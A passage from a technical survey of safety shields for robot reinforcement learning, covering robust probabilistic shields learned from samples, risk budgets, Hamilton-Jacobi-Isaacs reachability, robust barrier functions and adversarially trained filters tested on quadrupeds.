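| 1,000 | 30 | 2.0% to 4.3% | 5.8% |
| 2,000 | 60 | 2.3% to 3.8% | 4.9% |

With the shared error, 1,000 trials are no longer enough to allow the action, but 2,000 are.

Counting can never show that a transition is impossible. After 100 trials without a failure, the upper end of the interval for a single transition is still 3.6%. Engineers can supply the transition graph, which lists the possible outcomes, or they can assume that every possible outcome has at least some minimum probability $p_{\min}$. Under that assumption, if the lower ends for the observed outcomes add up to more than $1 - p_{\min}$, no other outcome is possible, because its probability would be below $p_{\min}$. With $p_{\min}$ = 1% and an action that always leads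 to the same state, ruling out other outcomes takes 368 trials at $\tau$ = 5%.

An unknown graph also requires more intervals, since any state might lead to any other. A grid with 225 states and five actions has at most 5,625 possible transitions if each action is known to have up to five outcomes, but 253,125 if the graph is unknown. The intervals become only about 17% wider, because their width grows slowly as $\tau$ shrinks.

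### Finding the worst probabilities

Given how dangerous each next state is, the program can easily find the worst distribution in $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$. It gives every next state its lower probability limit, then assigns the remaining probability to the most dangerous state until that state reaches its upper limit, then to the second most dangerous, and so on.

Suppose the cart accelerated in 1,000 trials. It ended up clear of the wall in 870 trials and close to it in 100, and it hit the wall in the other 30. The cart can always avoid failure from the clear state, but from the close state even the best policy fails 10% of the time.

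| Next state | Chance of later failure | Interval | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 100% | 2.0% to 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Close to the wall | 10% | 8.2% to 12.0% | 10.9% |
| Clear of the wall | 0% | 84.8% to 89.0% | 84.8% |

The lower limits add up to 95.0%, which leaves 5.0% to assign. In the worst case, 2.3 points go to collision, which brings it to its upper limit, and the other 2.7 go to the close state. The worst-case chance of failure is then 4.3% + 0.1 × 10.9%, or about 5.4%, compared with 4.0% using the observed frequencies. Under a 5% limit, a shield based on the observed frequencies would allow the acceleration, but a robust shield would not.

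To get the danger of every state, the program repeats this calculation across the whole model. Let $\beta(s)$ be the current figure for state $s$ and $U$ the set of failure states. The robust Bellman operator updates the figure to

$$(\mathcal{B}\beta)(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in U, \\ \displaystyle \min_{a}\, \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\,\beta(s') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

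The maximum represents the adversary's choice, and the minimum represents the choice of the safest action. For a temporal logic rule, $s$ is again a robot state paired with an automaton state.

If one more update does not raise $\beta$ in any state, then $\beta(s)$ is an upper bound on the failure probability from state $s$ under the safest policy and the worst adversary, so the program does not have to find the exact solution. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call such a $\beta$ inductive. A shield exists if the value of an inductive $\beta$ in the initial state is at most the permitted failure probability $p$.

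### A budget for risk

Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. Suppose a robot can wait safely for any length of time, but crossing a corridor ends in a collision 4% of the time. A shield that allows any action with a risk below 5% allows every crossing. After 20 crossings, the chance of at least one collision is 56%.

The shield by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore carries a violation budget $y$ from step to step. This is the failure probability that the policy may still use, and it starts at $p$. Along with each action, the policy proposes a budget $v(s')$ for every possible next state $s'$. Each $v(s')$ must be at least $\beta(s')$, since that much risk may be unavoidable.

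The policy may also choose its action at random. If $\rho$ is its distribution over pairs of an action $a$ and a budget plan $v$, the shield allows $\rho$ when

$$\mathbb{E}_{(a,v)\sim\rho}\Big[\, \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\, v(s') \,\Big] \le y.$$

The worst-case average of the next budgets must not exceed the current budget. A failure state needs a budget of 1, so the total chance of failure cannot exceed the initial budget.

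In the corridor, the robot starts with a budget of 5%. The first crossing uses 4 percentage points for the possible collision. The remaining point applies only to the 96% of cases in which the robot survives, so its new budget is 1%/0.96, or 1.04%. Crossing again with certainty would exceed this budget, but the robot may cross with a probability of 26% and otherwise wait, because 26% of 4% is 1.04%. The same rule applies to the cart, whose acceleration has a worst-case risk of 5.4%. If braking has a risk of 1%, a cart with a budget of 5% may accelerate with a probability of up to 91% and otherwise brake.

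The policy can divide the budget among the next states in any way that satisfies the rule. The implementation uses a simpler method that starts from $\beta$ and raises the budgets of all next states by the same amount, up to a maximum of 1, until the worst-case average reaches $y$. If the proposed actions are too risky even without an increase, the shield falls back on a safe distribution computed in advance.

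The budget plan also avoids an impossibility result from *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026). The result applies to shields whose only inputs are the history and the proposed choice of action. For any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP in which no such shield can both guarantee safety and leave every safe policy unchanged.

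Their argument for a threshold of 50% uses a coin toss that sends a robot to one of two rooms. Each room offers a safe action and one that always ends in failure. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room fails half the time, which is permitted, but a policy that takes it in both rooms always fails. When the robot is in the first room, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the second. Blocking the fatal action may therefore interfere with a safe policy, while allowing it in both rooms is unsafe.

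With a violation budget, the policy must assign each room its budget before the coin toss. It can assign 100% to the first room and 0% to the second, or the reverse, but not 100% to both. The shield can therefore allow either safe policy and still rule out the unsafe one.

### Conditions for safety and near-optimal reward

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that follows the shield is safe on the true MDP under these conditions:

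- The true transition probabilities lie in the learned intervals. This holds with the confidence that the engineers chose, such as 95%.
- The function $\beta$ is inductive, and its value in the initial state is at most $p$.
- The shield's model has finitely many states. The real system may have infinitely many, provided that the model captures everything relevant to safety.

The shield also never runs out of options. After any sequence of allowed choices, another allowed choice exists.

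A second set of theorems bounds how much reward the robot can lose by using the shield. They require $\beta$ to be strictly below $p$ in the initial state. If the shield uses a simplified state, each history of simplified states must also correspond to only one history of full states. When engineers know the robust MDP exactly, the loss shrinks to zero as $\beta$ approaches the exact solution. In that limit, the shield excludes no policy that is safe for the whole uncertainty set.

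For a learned model, the loss also depends on the largest distance $\eta$ between a true distribution and one in the learned set. As a fraction of the largest possible difference in return, the limit for rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step is at least

$$\min_{T}\Big(\gamma^{T} + \frac{T\eta}{\kappa + T\eta}\Big),$$

where $\kappa$ is the slack and $T$ a number of steps. With $\gamma$ = 0.99, a slack of 1% and an $\eta$ of only 0.1%, this is about 99%, so the theorem permits the loss of nearly all the reward. It shows that the shield becomes near-optimal with enough data, but it is no guide to how much data a particular task needs.

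### Tests against shields built on point estimates

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shields on three environments with two variants each. None of them is a robot.

| Environment | States in the shield's model | Permitted chance of violation |
|---|---|---|
| Media streaming, with a limit on use of the fast mode | 1,040 | 50% |
| Media streaming, with a random danger level | 2,222 | 50% |
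| Grid with bombs to avoid | 225 | 50% |
| The same grid, where the agent must reach a medic soon after touching a bomb | 4,950 | 1% |
| Pacman with one ghost | 4,624 | 5% |
| Pacman, with moves that sometimes slip | 4,624 | 50% |

The Pacman model omits the coins because they affect the reward but not safety. Including them would multiply the number of states by up to $2^{28}$.

The tests compared four shields. The first was computed from the true probabilities, and the second from observed frequencies treated as exact. The other two were robust, one with a known transition graph and the other with a graph learned using a minimum probability. The learned models used between 10 and 20,000 simulated samples for each state-action pair, and the robust ones had an overall confidence of 95%.

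Both robust shields met the required safety threshold wherever the program could build them. The shield built from point estimates often missed it at small and moderate sample sizes, although it frequently earned a high reward. The robust shields were much safer than required and earned less reward when samples were few, but their rewards approached those of the shield built from the true probabilities as the number of samples grew.

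In some cases there was too little data to compute a robust shield. In the slippery Pacman game, for example, small samples gave intervals so wide that no policy could meet the threshold in the worst case. When the graph was unknown, computing the shield also required a minimum number of samples to rule out further transitions.

The tests are weak evidence about small failure probabilities, so the argument for using the shield at low thresholds depends on the proof. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, and the results are averages over three random seeds. Even if all 45 episodes had no violations, the true rate could still be as high as 6.4%, which is above the limit in both stricter tasks. The other four tasks permit a violation in half of all episodes, far more than an engineer would accept for a robot near people.

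### Shields from a fixed data set and during training

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can place their simulator in any state and try any action as often as they like. Two other probabilistic shields from 2026 also use intervals but need less control over how the data are collected. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) starts from a fixed set of recorded runs. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) updates the shield throughout the policy's training, using data collected during that training.

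| | Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | Galesloot and colleagues | Brorholt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Simulator that can start in any state | Recorded runs of an earlier policy | The policy's own training runs |
| Transition graph | Known, or learned with a minimum probability | Known | Known |
| Limit applies to | Total risk from the start | Risk from the current state onwards | Risk over the next 100 steps, by default |
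| If no action meets the limit | Cannot happen once a shield exists | Allows the safest actions | Allows the safest actions |

The limits in the last two columns do not include the risk that the robot has already taken, as in the corridor example. Galesloot and colleagues guarantee with high confidence that after each allowed action, some continuation keeps the future risk below the limit, but the policy does not have to follow that continuation. Their proof assumes that every state has an action that meets the limit. Where no action does, the shield allows the actions closest to the limit, and the guarantee no longer applies.

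Galesloot and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which is simpler but gives wider intervals than Clopper-Pearson. For 30 failures in 1,000 trials and $\tau$ = 5%, it adds 4.3 percentage points to the estimate of 3%, so the upper end is 7.3%, compared with 4.3% for Clopper-Pearson. At the same failure rate, Hoeffding's inequality needs about 4,600 trials to bring the upper end below 5%, while Clopper-Pearson needs about 500.

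The study ran each of its four benchmarks 1,000 times. With little data, policies trained under the shield earned more reward than unshielded ones. In a Pacman game with about 118,000 states, the average of the ten worst shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs, at every data size. On a simulated frozen lake, shielded policies with small data sets avoided the holes but never reached the goal. The study reports reward, which includes penalties for unsafe states, but not how often the policies failed, so it does not show whether they stayed within the risk limit.

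In some benchmarks, the earlier policy performed worse under a shield computed from more data. The extra data had narrowed the intervals, so more actions met the fixed limit and the shield corrected fewer of the policy's mistakes.

A shield that learns during training can prevent the exploration it needs. If an action has rarely been tried, the interval for its failure probability is wide. A robust shield uses the upper end of the interval and blocks the action, so the interval stays wide. An optimistic shield avoids this by using the lower end. If the failure probability is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the robust shield blocks the action and the optimistic one allows it. By default, Brorholt and colleagues keep the robust shield but let the policy choose an unchecked random action 5% of the time, so safety during training is not guaranteed. Their default method for estimating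 the intervals also has no statistical guarantee.

The tests covered five simulated environments, with 100 repetitions of each configuration and a 5% limit on the failure rate. In one environment, where the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well, the final policy failed in about 4% of episodes with the default shield and in 99.2% without one. In an aircraft-avoidance task, the shielded policy still exceeded the limit, failing in 8.3% of episodes. The policy had settled on the first tolerable route, and the shield kept it there because less explored routes had wider intervals.

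The shield's horizon, the number of steps it looks ahead, can determine whether the policy fails. One environment has a safe road and a more rewarding road with a risk at every step, both 100 steps long. The policy took the risky road and failed in 40.1% of episodes when the horizon was at most 75 steps, but took the safe road and never failed when the horizon was 100 steps or more.

### What samples from a simulator certify

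An interval estimated from simulator samples contains the simulator's transition probability with the stated confidence, so the proof applies to the simulator. It applies to the robot only if the robot's probabilities also lie in the intervals, which cannot be tested in simulation.

Adding more simulated trials can make the shield less safe on the robot. Suppose an action fails 3% of the time in simulation but 6% of the time on the robot, and the highest acceptable rate is 5%. After 100 simulated trials with three failures, the interval is 0.6% to 8.5%. It happens to include the robot's 6%, and the shield blocks the action because the upper end is above 5%. After 1,000 trials with 30 failures, the interval narrows to 2.0% to 4.3%. It no longer includes 6%, and the shield allows the action even though it fails too often on the robot.

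Engineers can widen the intervals to cover the difference between simulator and robot. If the failure probabilities differ by at most 3 percentage points, the upper end after 1,000 trials becomes 7.3%, and the shield blocks the action again. But that 3-point bound has to come from hardware tests or an assumption about the robot. Widening also doesn't add outcomes missing from the transition graph, so if the simulated wheels never slip sideways, the model still gives sideways slip a probability of zero.

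Taking all the samples on the robot avoids this problem but takes a long time. The small grid with bombs has 1,125 state-action pairs. At 20,000 samples each and 0.1 s per sample, a robot would need 26 days of continuous operation, plus the time to return it to each starting state. Some of those trials would also end in the failures that the shield is supposed to prevent. Recorded runs, which Galesloot and colleagues use, are an easier source of real data, but they contain few examples of actions that the earlier policy avoided. The intervals for those actions stay wide, so the shield will usually block the actions.

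## Computing a shield as a game against a disturbance in continuous state spaces

A worst-case grid labels each cell safe or unsafe. Another approach gives each state a number, the safety margin that the robot can still guarantee in the worst case. This number changes gradually across most of the state space, so engineers can approximate it with a neural network when a robot has too many state variables for a grid. The proof of safety applies to the exact number, not to the network's approximation.

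### The safety value function

Let $g(x)$ be a function that is negative exactly on the failure set, such as the cart's distance to the wall. The safety value function is

$$V(x) = \max_{\pi^u}\, \min_{\pi^d}\, \min_{t \ge 0}\; g(x_t), \qquad x_0 = x.$$

For each control strategy $\pi^u$, the disturbance strategy $\pi^d$ minimizes the margin, and $V$ is the largest of these minimum margins over all control strategies. The cart's best strategy is full braking, and the worst disturbance is a constant +1 m/s². This gives $V = s - v^2/6$, where $s$ is the distance to the wall and $v$ is the speed. At 0.6 m and 1.5 m/s, $V$ is 0.225 m.

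The smallest margin over the whole future is either the margin now or the smallest margin from the next state onwards, whichever is lower. This observation leads to the Isaacs equation, named after the mathematician Rufus Isaacs:

$$V(x) = \min\Big\{\, g(x),\; \max_{u}\, \min_{d}\, V\big(f(x,u,d)\big) \Big\}.$$

The table works out the second term for three of the cart's commands. Each entry is the value in metres after 0.1 s.

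| Command | $d = -1$ m/s² | $d = 0$ | $d = +1$ m/s² | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at 4 m/s² | 0.308 | 0.268 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Coast | 0.128 | 0.075 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 0.018 | −0.042 | −0.105 | −0.105 |

The minimum over $d$ is the lowest entry in each row, and the maximum over $u$ is the largest of these, 0.225 m, which comes from braking. This is less than the present margin of 0.6 m, so $V(x)$ is 0.225 m, as before.

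Because the minimum is inside the maximum, the disturbance moves second, so each command is evaluated against the disturbance that is worst for it. Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022), in *ISAACS*, describe this as an informational advantage for the disturbance. In the earlier corridor gust example, this order gives a value of −5 cm, and the reverse order would give +5 cm. A real gust does not react to commands, but model error often depends on them, as when brakes deliver 10% less than requested.

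The states with $V \ge 0$ form the robust safe set. If $V(x) \ge 0$, the robot is outside the failure set now, and some command keeps $V$ at or above zero at the next state under every disturbance. Choosing such a command at every step keeps the robot outside the failure set forever. If $V(x) < 0$, then for every control strategy, some disturbance strategy brings the margin below zero at some point.

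In continuous time, the Isaacs equation becomes a partial differential equation, and engineers call the method Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs reachability analysis.

### The switching filter and the cost of a grid

With $V$ known, a shield can use a simple rule:

$$u = \begin{cases} u^{\text{task}} & \text{if } \min_{d} V\big(f(x,u^{\text{task}},d)\big) \ge 0, \\ \arg\max_{u}\, \min_{d} V\big(f(x,u,d)\big) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

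This is the robust shield's check in terms of $V$. Here $u^{\text{task}}$ is the command the task policy proposes, and the backup policy picks the command with the highest worst-case value.

Hsu and colleagues describe a version that checks only the current state and intervenes when $V(x)$ falls below a threshold $\epsilon$. It needs no prediction, but the threshold must be at least as large as the largest drop in value during one control step. At 1.5 m/s, accelerating for one step can lower the cart's value by 33 cm. With a threshold of zero, the filter would allow this acceleration at a value of 22.5 cm, and 0.1 s later it could be too late to guarantee the cart's safety.

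To solve the equation on a grid, a program starts with $V = g$ and applies the right-hand side repeatedly until the values stop changing. After $k$ rounds, the values account only for the next $k$ steps, so stopping too early makes some unsafe states look safe. Interpolating between grid points also introduces an error, which shrinks as the grid gets finer but can make the values too high or too low. This error can also make an unsafe state look safe, and a finite-state game avoids it by listing every successor.

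For a simulated car with five state variables, Hsu and colleagues needed a grid of about 91 million values (0.7 GB), with about 39 divisions per variable. A sixth variable at the same resolution would require about 3.5 billion values and 27 GB. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six state variables, and a four-legged robot has 30 to 50.

### Control barrier functions

The switching filter does nothing until the last moment and then takes over completely. A control barrier function lets a shield intervene earlier and more gently. It is a function $h$ whose nonnegative region contains no failure states and for which the robot can always limit how fast $h$ falls. In discrete time, the robust condition is

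$$\max_{u}\, \min_{d}\; h\big(f(x,u,d)\big) \ge \beta\big(h(x)\big) \qquad \text{wherever } h(x) \ge 0,$$

where $\beta$ is zero at zero and increases from there. If $\beta(r) = r/2$, the robot may use up at most half of its remaining barrier value in one step. The shield then looks for the command closest to the proposed one that meets this limit for every disturbance.

Oh and colleagues distinguish two ways of making such a barrier robust, mostly in continuous time. One subtracts a compensation term $\sigma$ from the nominal rate of change $\dot h_0$:

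$$\dot h_0(x,u) - \sigma(x,u) \ge -\alpha\big(h(x)\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ limits how fast $h$ may fall, and $\sigma$ is an upper bound on the harm the disturbance can do. The other way keeps the minimum itself:

$$\min_{d}\, \dot h(x,u,d) \ge -\alpha\big(h(x)\big).$$

If $\sigma$ is larger than the true worst effect, the compensated condition rules out some safe commands. If it rules out every command in some state, engineers have to choose a barrier with a smaller safe region.

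For example, suppose the cart can overshoot its commanded acceleration by 1 m/s², but its brakes lose at most 0.4 m/s². An engineer who covers both errors with a single compensation of 1 m/s² can count on a deceleration of only 3 m/s², so stopping from 1.5 m/s takes 0.375 m. Keeping the minimum applies to each command only its own error, so the guaranteed deceleration is 3.6 m/s² and stopping takes 0.313 m. Only the second calculation certifies that a cart moving at this speed 0.35 m from the wall is safe.

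Keeping the minimum requires describing the uncertainty in a form that lets a program find the worst disturbance quickly. Existing methods also need explicit equations for the robot. Neither approach helps if the engineer picked a poor $h$.

### Training an adversary to replace the exact minimum

For robots with many state variables, neural networks can approximate both the value function and the two players. Hsu and colleagues train three networks in simulation. A critic estimates the safety value, a controller tries to keep it high, and an adversary picks disturbances within the bound to lower it. Training repeats these steps:

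1. Start an episode in a random state, with an adversary drawn from a list of the strongest ones so far.
2. Simulate the game and store every transition.
3. Adjust the critic so that its estimates agree better with the Isaacs equation.
4. Adjust the adversary to lower the critic's estimate and, less often, the controller to raise it.
5. Play saved controllers and adversaries against each other from time to time, and drop the weakest.

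Updating the adversary more often than the controller approximates the order of moves in the equation, because the adversary adapts to a nearly fixed controller. The list of past adversaries makes the controller less likely to specialize against a single opponent.

Training also changes the equation. As Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances*, point out, the original update is not a contraction, meaning that it doesn't necessarily bring two different estimates closer together. It even has useless solutions, since any constant below the lowest value of $g$ satisfies it. They therefore use a discounted version,

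$$V(x) = (1-\gamma)\, g(x) + \gamma \min\Big\{\, g(x),\; \max_{u}\, \min_{d}\, V\big(f(x,u,d)\big) \Big\},$$

which has a single solution for each $\gamma$ below 1. With finitely many states and actions, their algorithm provably converges to that solution, which approaches the true value function as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The proof does not extend to their neural version.

Discounting makes this equation optimistic, because it mixes the present margin into the estimate of the future. Suppose a robot has a margin of 1 m for the next ten steps, after which the margin unavoidably falls to −0.1 m and stays there. With $\gamma$ = 0.99, the discounted value is slightly above zero, so the state counts as safe.

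*ISAACS* compared the learned networks with the grid solution for the five-variable car. The critic misclassified states as safe at a rate of 1.4% and as unsafe at a rate of 20.4%. Against the true worst disturbance, the learned controller failed from 10.4% of the states that the best controller could have kept safe. Simulating the learned controller against the learned adversary missed 12% of the states where the controller failed in the true worst case, misclassifying them as safe.

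In filtering tests from 395 starting states, a filter based on the sign of the critic kept 94% of runs safe, and a filter that simulated the game kept 99% safe. Raising the critic's threshold to 0.05 prevented every failure in the test, but Hsu and colleagues note that such a threshold needs manual tuning, which is difficult before deployment. Their guaranteed filter checks every disturbance within the bound instead of using the learned adversary.

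Later work addressed training stability. *MAGICS* (2024) proves that a modified algorithm converges locally to an equilibrium of the game between the networks. At this equilibrium, small changes to either player's network do not improve that player's result, but a very different disturbance could still defeat the controller. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses this algorithm for a two-robot game with 62 observed quantities and 12 control inputs. In *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, the learned value also depends on an estimate of the current disturbance.

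### Hardware tests on two quadrupeds

*Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) applied adversarial training to walking robots with 36 state variables. Its game also has a target set, which is a stable stance that the robot can hold indefinitely. The robot wins if it reaches the target without first entering the failure set.

At runtime, the gameplay filter simulates the task policy's next action followed by the learned backup policy, while the learned adversary applies disturbances throughout. If the simulated robot reaches the target set safely, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over. The filter checks this single simulated run instead of all possible disturbances, so its reliability depends on how well the adversary finds harmful ones.

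Requiring a stable stance protects against dangers beyond the end of the lookahead simulation. In simulated tests, a filter with this requirement kept all runs safe however far it looked ahead. A version that only checked for falls did worse at short horizons than the task policy without a filter, because a robot can be upright when the lookahead ends but about to fall.

During training, the adversary could apply a force of up to 50 N to the torso. Nguyen and colleagues then had people pull on a Ghost Robotics Spirit S40 as it walked. They also tested the robot on irregular terrain, which the training had not included. The critic filter in the table uses the learned value with a tuned threshold.

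| Spirit S40 | Gameplay filter | Critic filter | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with tugs and no fall | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Tugs withstood | 53 of 56 | 22 of 28 | 6 of 16 |
| Runs on irregular terrain without a fall | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Average time to cross the terrain | 41.2 s | 33.5 s | 16.4 s |

All three falls with the gameplay filter involved forces above the 50 N bound, the weakest peaking at 52.7 N. With the critic filter, the robot fell at 40 N, which is within the bound. The tugs differed from run to run, and Nguyen and colleagues caution against treating the results as a precise comparison. The sample is also small enough that even ten successes in ten runs would be compatible with a true fall rate of up to 26%.

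On a Unitree Go2, the gameplay filter prevented a fall in 8 of 10 runs, compared with 7 of 10 for the manufacturer's walking controller. The filter failed only at forces above 100 N. The robot did not fall with either one in the five runs where the force stayed within 50 N, so this test shows little advantage for the filter over a good commercial controller.

A separate pulling test supports using an adversary rather than random disturbances in training. The adversarially trained controller withstood 100 to 150 N, depending on the direction of the pull, while one trained with random disturbances withstood 43 to 72 N. Random forces rarely produce the worst combination, and Nguyen and colleagues note that the chance of producing it falls exponentially with the number of disturbance inputs.

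### A barrier built from the value function

Oh and colleagues combine the gentler intervention of a barrier with the full robust safe set. They prove that $V$ is itself a valid robust barrier function, so engineers do not have to invent one. To avoid needing the robot's equations at runtime, they define a value for each combination of state, command and disturbance,

$$Q(x,u,d) = \min\big\{\, g(x),\; V\big(f(x,u,d)\big) \big\}.$$

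The filter then applies the command closest to the proposed one that satisfies

$$\min_{d}\, Q(x,u,d) \ge \beta\big(V(x)\big), \qquad \text{where } \beta(r) \le r.$$

The backup policy always satisfies this constraint, because its worst-case $Q$ equals $V(x)$, which is at least $\beta(V(x))$. Every state in the robust safe set therefore has a command that satisfies the constraint. After any such command, the next value is at least $\beta(V(x))$, which is nonnegative, so the robot stays in the set.

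In the cart example, the current value is 0.225 m, so with $\beta(r) = r/2$ the worst next value must be at least 0.113 m. The allowed command closest to the proposed acceleration of 2 m/s² is braking at about 1.7 m/s², whereas the switching filter would have braked at 4 m/s². A $\beta$ close to zero would permit accelerating at 0.3 m/s². The choice of $\beta$ changes how early the filter acts but not the set of safe starting states.

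For a pendulum balancing upright, Oh and colleagues compared their learned neural network function with two handwritten barriers and a grid solution. A motor and a bounded disturbance force act on the pendulum, which fails if it tilts more than 60 degrees. At the upright position, the two handwritten barriers allow speeds of up to 0.5 and 1.0 rad/s, although the motor can stop the fall from about 3.0 rad/s even against the worst disturbance. The neural network's safe set nearly matched the grid solution. The learned filter and both handwritten ones were safe in 20 runs each, starting near the edge of their own sets, against a disturbance computed to defeat them.

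The second experiment simulated the Go2 with 36 state variables and an adversary that could push anywhere on the torso with up to 50 N. Over 50 trials, the new filter kept the robot safe every time. The switching filter kept it safe in 38% of trials, and the task policy alone in 16%. The switching filter also alternated so often between the task and backup policies that the robot made little forward progress. Oh and colleagues attribute the robot's falls under the switching filter to errors in the learned networks, which matter more when a filter waits until the last moment to intervene.

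Two features of the test favor the new filter. Its constraint predicts the disturbance using the same learned adversary that attacked the robot in the trials. The switching filter used a threshold of zero, though a positive threshold had greatly improved the critic filter on Hsu and colleagues' car. Even with no failures in 50 trials, the true failure rate against this adversary could be as high as 6%.

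### The exact function and its learned approximation

The proof by Oh and colleagues assumes that $V$ and $Q$ satisfy the Isaacs equation exactly and that the minimum is the true minimum over all disturbances. The quadruped's filter instead estimates $Q$ with a neural network and replaces the minimum with a single disturbance supplied by a second network.

An adversary trained only against the backup policy may miss the worst disturbance for other commands, which the filter also has to evaluate. Oh and colleagues therefore train another adversary that takes the command as input, using controllers from many training runs as its opponents. If this adversary is locally optimal, the constraint also holds for disturbance policies whose network parameters are close to its own. This is much weaker than safety for every disturbance in the set, and the constraint is on the learned $Q$, which may be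 wrong.

A poor backup policy makes the filter too cautious, because the simulated robot fails where a better controller would succeed. A poor adversary makes the filter too permissive, because any disturbance other than the worst gives a higher value. In the cart's table, an adversary that mistakenly pushed the cart away from the wall would give acceleration a value of +0.018 m instead of −0.105 m, and the filter would allow a command that leads to a crash.

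Oh and colleagues suggest checking the finished networks by statistical calibration or by simulating the game at runtime. These checks can certify a learned filter, but each rests on its own assumptions about the test samples, the simulator or the adversary.

### Keeping the learning error on the safe side

Some error is unavoidable, so researchers have tried to make networks err towards caution, for example by training two critics and using the lower estimate. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) does this to counter overestimated values, and also ends simulated runs when they leave the region the training data support. Both critics can still overestimate the value of the same state.

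Discounting lowers the values instead of raising them when the equation includes a target set, as in the gameplay filter, because the discounted update then mixes in a term that is negative everywhere outside the target.

The value can never exceed the present margin, and another technique builds this limit into the network. The filters in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* compute the margin directly and learn only a nonnegative amount to subtract from it. Training error therefore cannot make the inside of a detected obstacle look safe. But if the network subtracts too little, a cart 1 cm from the wall and moving at 1.5 m/s still counts as safe.

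Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, add a second condition. For a function $W(x,\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the remaining time, they require

$$W(x,\tau) \le g(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{u}\, \nabla_x W \cdot f(x,u) - \frac{\partial W}{\partial \tau} \ge 0 \;\; \text{where } W \ge 0.$$

The second inequality means that some command keeps $W$ from decreasing over time. If $W$ starts nonnegative, it stays nonnegative, and so does the margin, which is never smaller than $W$. Every state with $W \ge 0$ is therefore safe until the end of the time horizon. A function that meets both conditions is a subsolution, and it can underestimate the safe set but never overestimate it.

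Earlier neural solvers, such as DeepReach, train the network to satisfy the equation as an equality. Jang and Xiao prove that this biases the network towards overestimating safety. Value functions have kinks, for instance where the best way around an obstacle switches from left to right. A network can satisfy the equation everywhere except at the kinks and still be wrong, and any such error is an overestimate of the true value. Their training method raises $W$ as far as possible while penalizing violations of the inequality, and it searches for the worst violations to train on again.

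Jang and Xiao developed this method for systems without a disturbance. The argument for subsolutions would still hold with a minimum over disturbances inside the maximum, but the proof about equality training relies on a convexity property that such a minimum generally destroys. Even without disturbances, the network satisfies the inequality only approximately, and they claim no formal guarantee.

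Jang and Xiao tested the method on a simulated car that must avoid circular obstacles for one second. In nine types of scene with at most six obstacles near the car, the network labeled no unsafe state as safe, and no run ended in a collision. It correctly labeled between 97% and 99.9% of the safe states. Each of six competing methods had collisions or labeled some unsafe states as safe. One of them, a filter from the navigation dissertation that learns only the subtracted amount, made this labeling error in every scene, even though Jang and Xiao had retrained it and adapted it to their scenes. Their own network also labeled some unsafe states as safe when they trained it only on the equality, and it had collisions in up to 0.14% of runs.

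In more crowded scenes, the network merges obstacles into larger ones to stay within its limit of six. Merging is cautious in principle, but some merged obstacles were larger than any in training. In one scene, the network classified 784 unsafe grid points as safe. All of them lay outside the trained range, so a runtime check on the inputs would have flagged them.

The ten-variable state space of a simulated quadrotor was too large for a grid, so Jang and Xiao tried about 1,000 sampled command sequences from each state. They compared each method's claims with the states from which at least one sequence avoided every obstacle. The table shows the share of these states that each method claimed were safe, followed by the collision rate of runs that started in states it claimed were safe.

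| Scene | Jang and Xiao | Earlier network that takes obstacle positions as input | DeepReach, retrained for each scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few obstacles | 99.5%, 0.004% | 99.8%, 0.05% | 100%, 0.10% |
| Many obstacles | 79.3%, 0.16% | 99.0%, 0.60% | 99.7%, 0.29% |
| Large room | 96.4%, 0.025% | 97.8%, 0.18% | 99.8%, 13.2% |

Among many obstacles, the new method left out a fifth of the safe states and still had some collisions. DeepReach's 13.2% collision rate in the large room arose because the commands derived from the network's gradient did not follow the safe path that existed. Over 99% of the states it classified as safe there were in the reference set. A filter that switches to such a backup policy can therefore fail even when its safe set is almost entirely correct.

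## Checking actions during operation with inflated reachable sets

A shield can check, while the robot runs, whether a particular backup maneuver is still safe. The check starts from the robot's current state and covers only the next few seconds, so the shield does not need a value for every state, either from a grid or from a learned function. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) simulates the maneuver with an exact model and no disturbance. A robust shield instead computes a reachable tube that contains the robot's path under every disturbance within the bound.

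### The procedure and its proof

For each control period, the shield carries out five steps:

1. Predict the set of states the robot could be in when the period begins, including measurement error.
2. Apply the policy's proposed action for one period.
3. Append a backup maneuver, such as full braking, that ends in a terminal set, where a known controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely.
4. Compute the reachable tube of this whole plan for every disturbance in the uncertainty set.
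5. If the tube avoids the failure set and ends inside the terminal set, execute the action and store the new backup. Otherwise, continue the last backup that passed.

One can prove by induction that the shield has a verified backup for the robot's current state at the start of every period. Suppose this is true for one period. If the new plan passes, the robot executes its first action and ends up inside the tube, so the rest of the plan is a verified backup for the next period. If the new plan fails, the robot executes the next part of the old backup, and the remainder is still verified. A robot that has completed its backup is in the terminal set and stays there. In each case the robot avoids the failure set during the period and starts the next one with a verified backup.

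The tube covers only a few seconds, but the terminal set extends the guarantee indefinitely. The tube also covers the states between decision times, which a grid leaves out.

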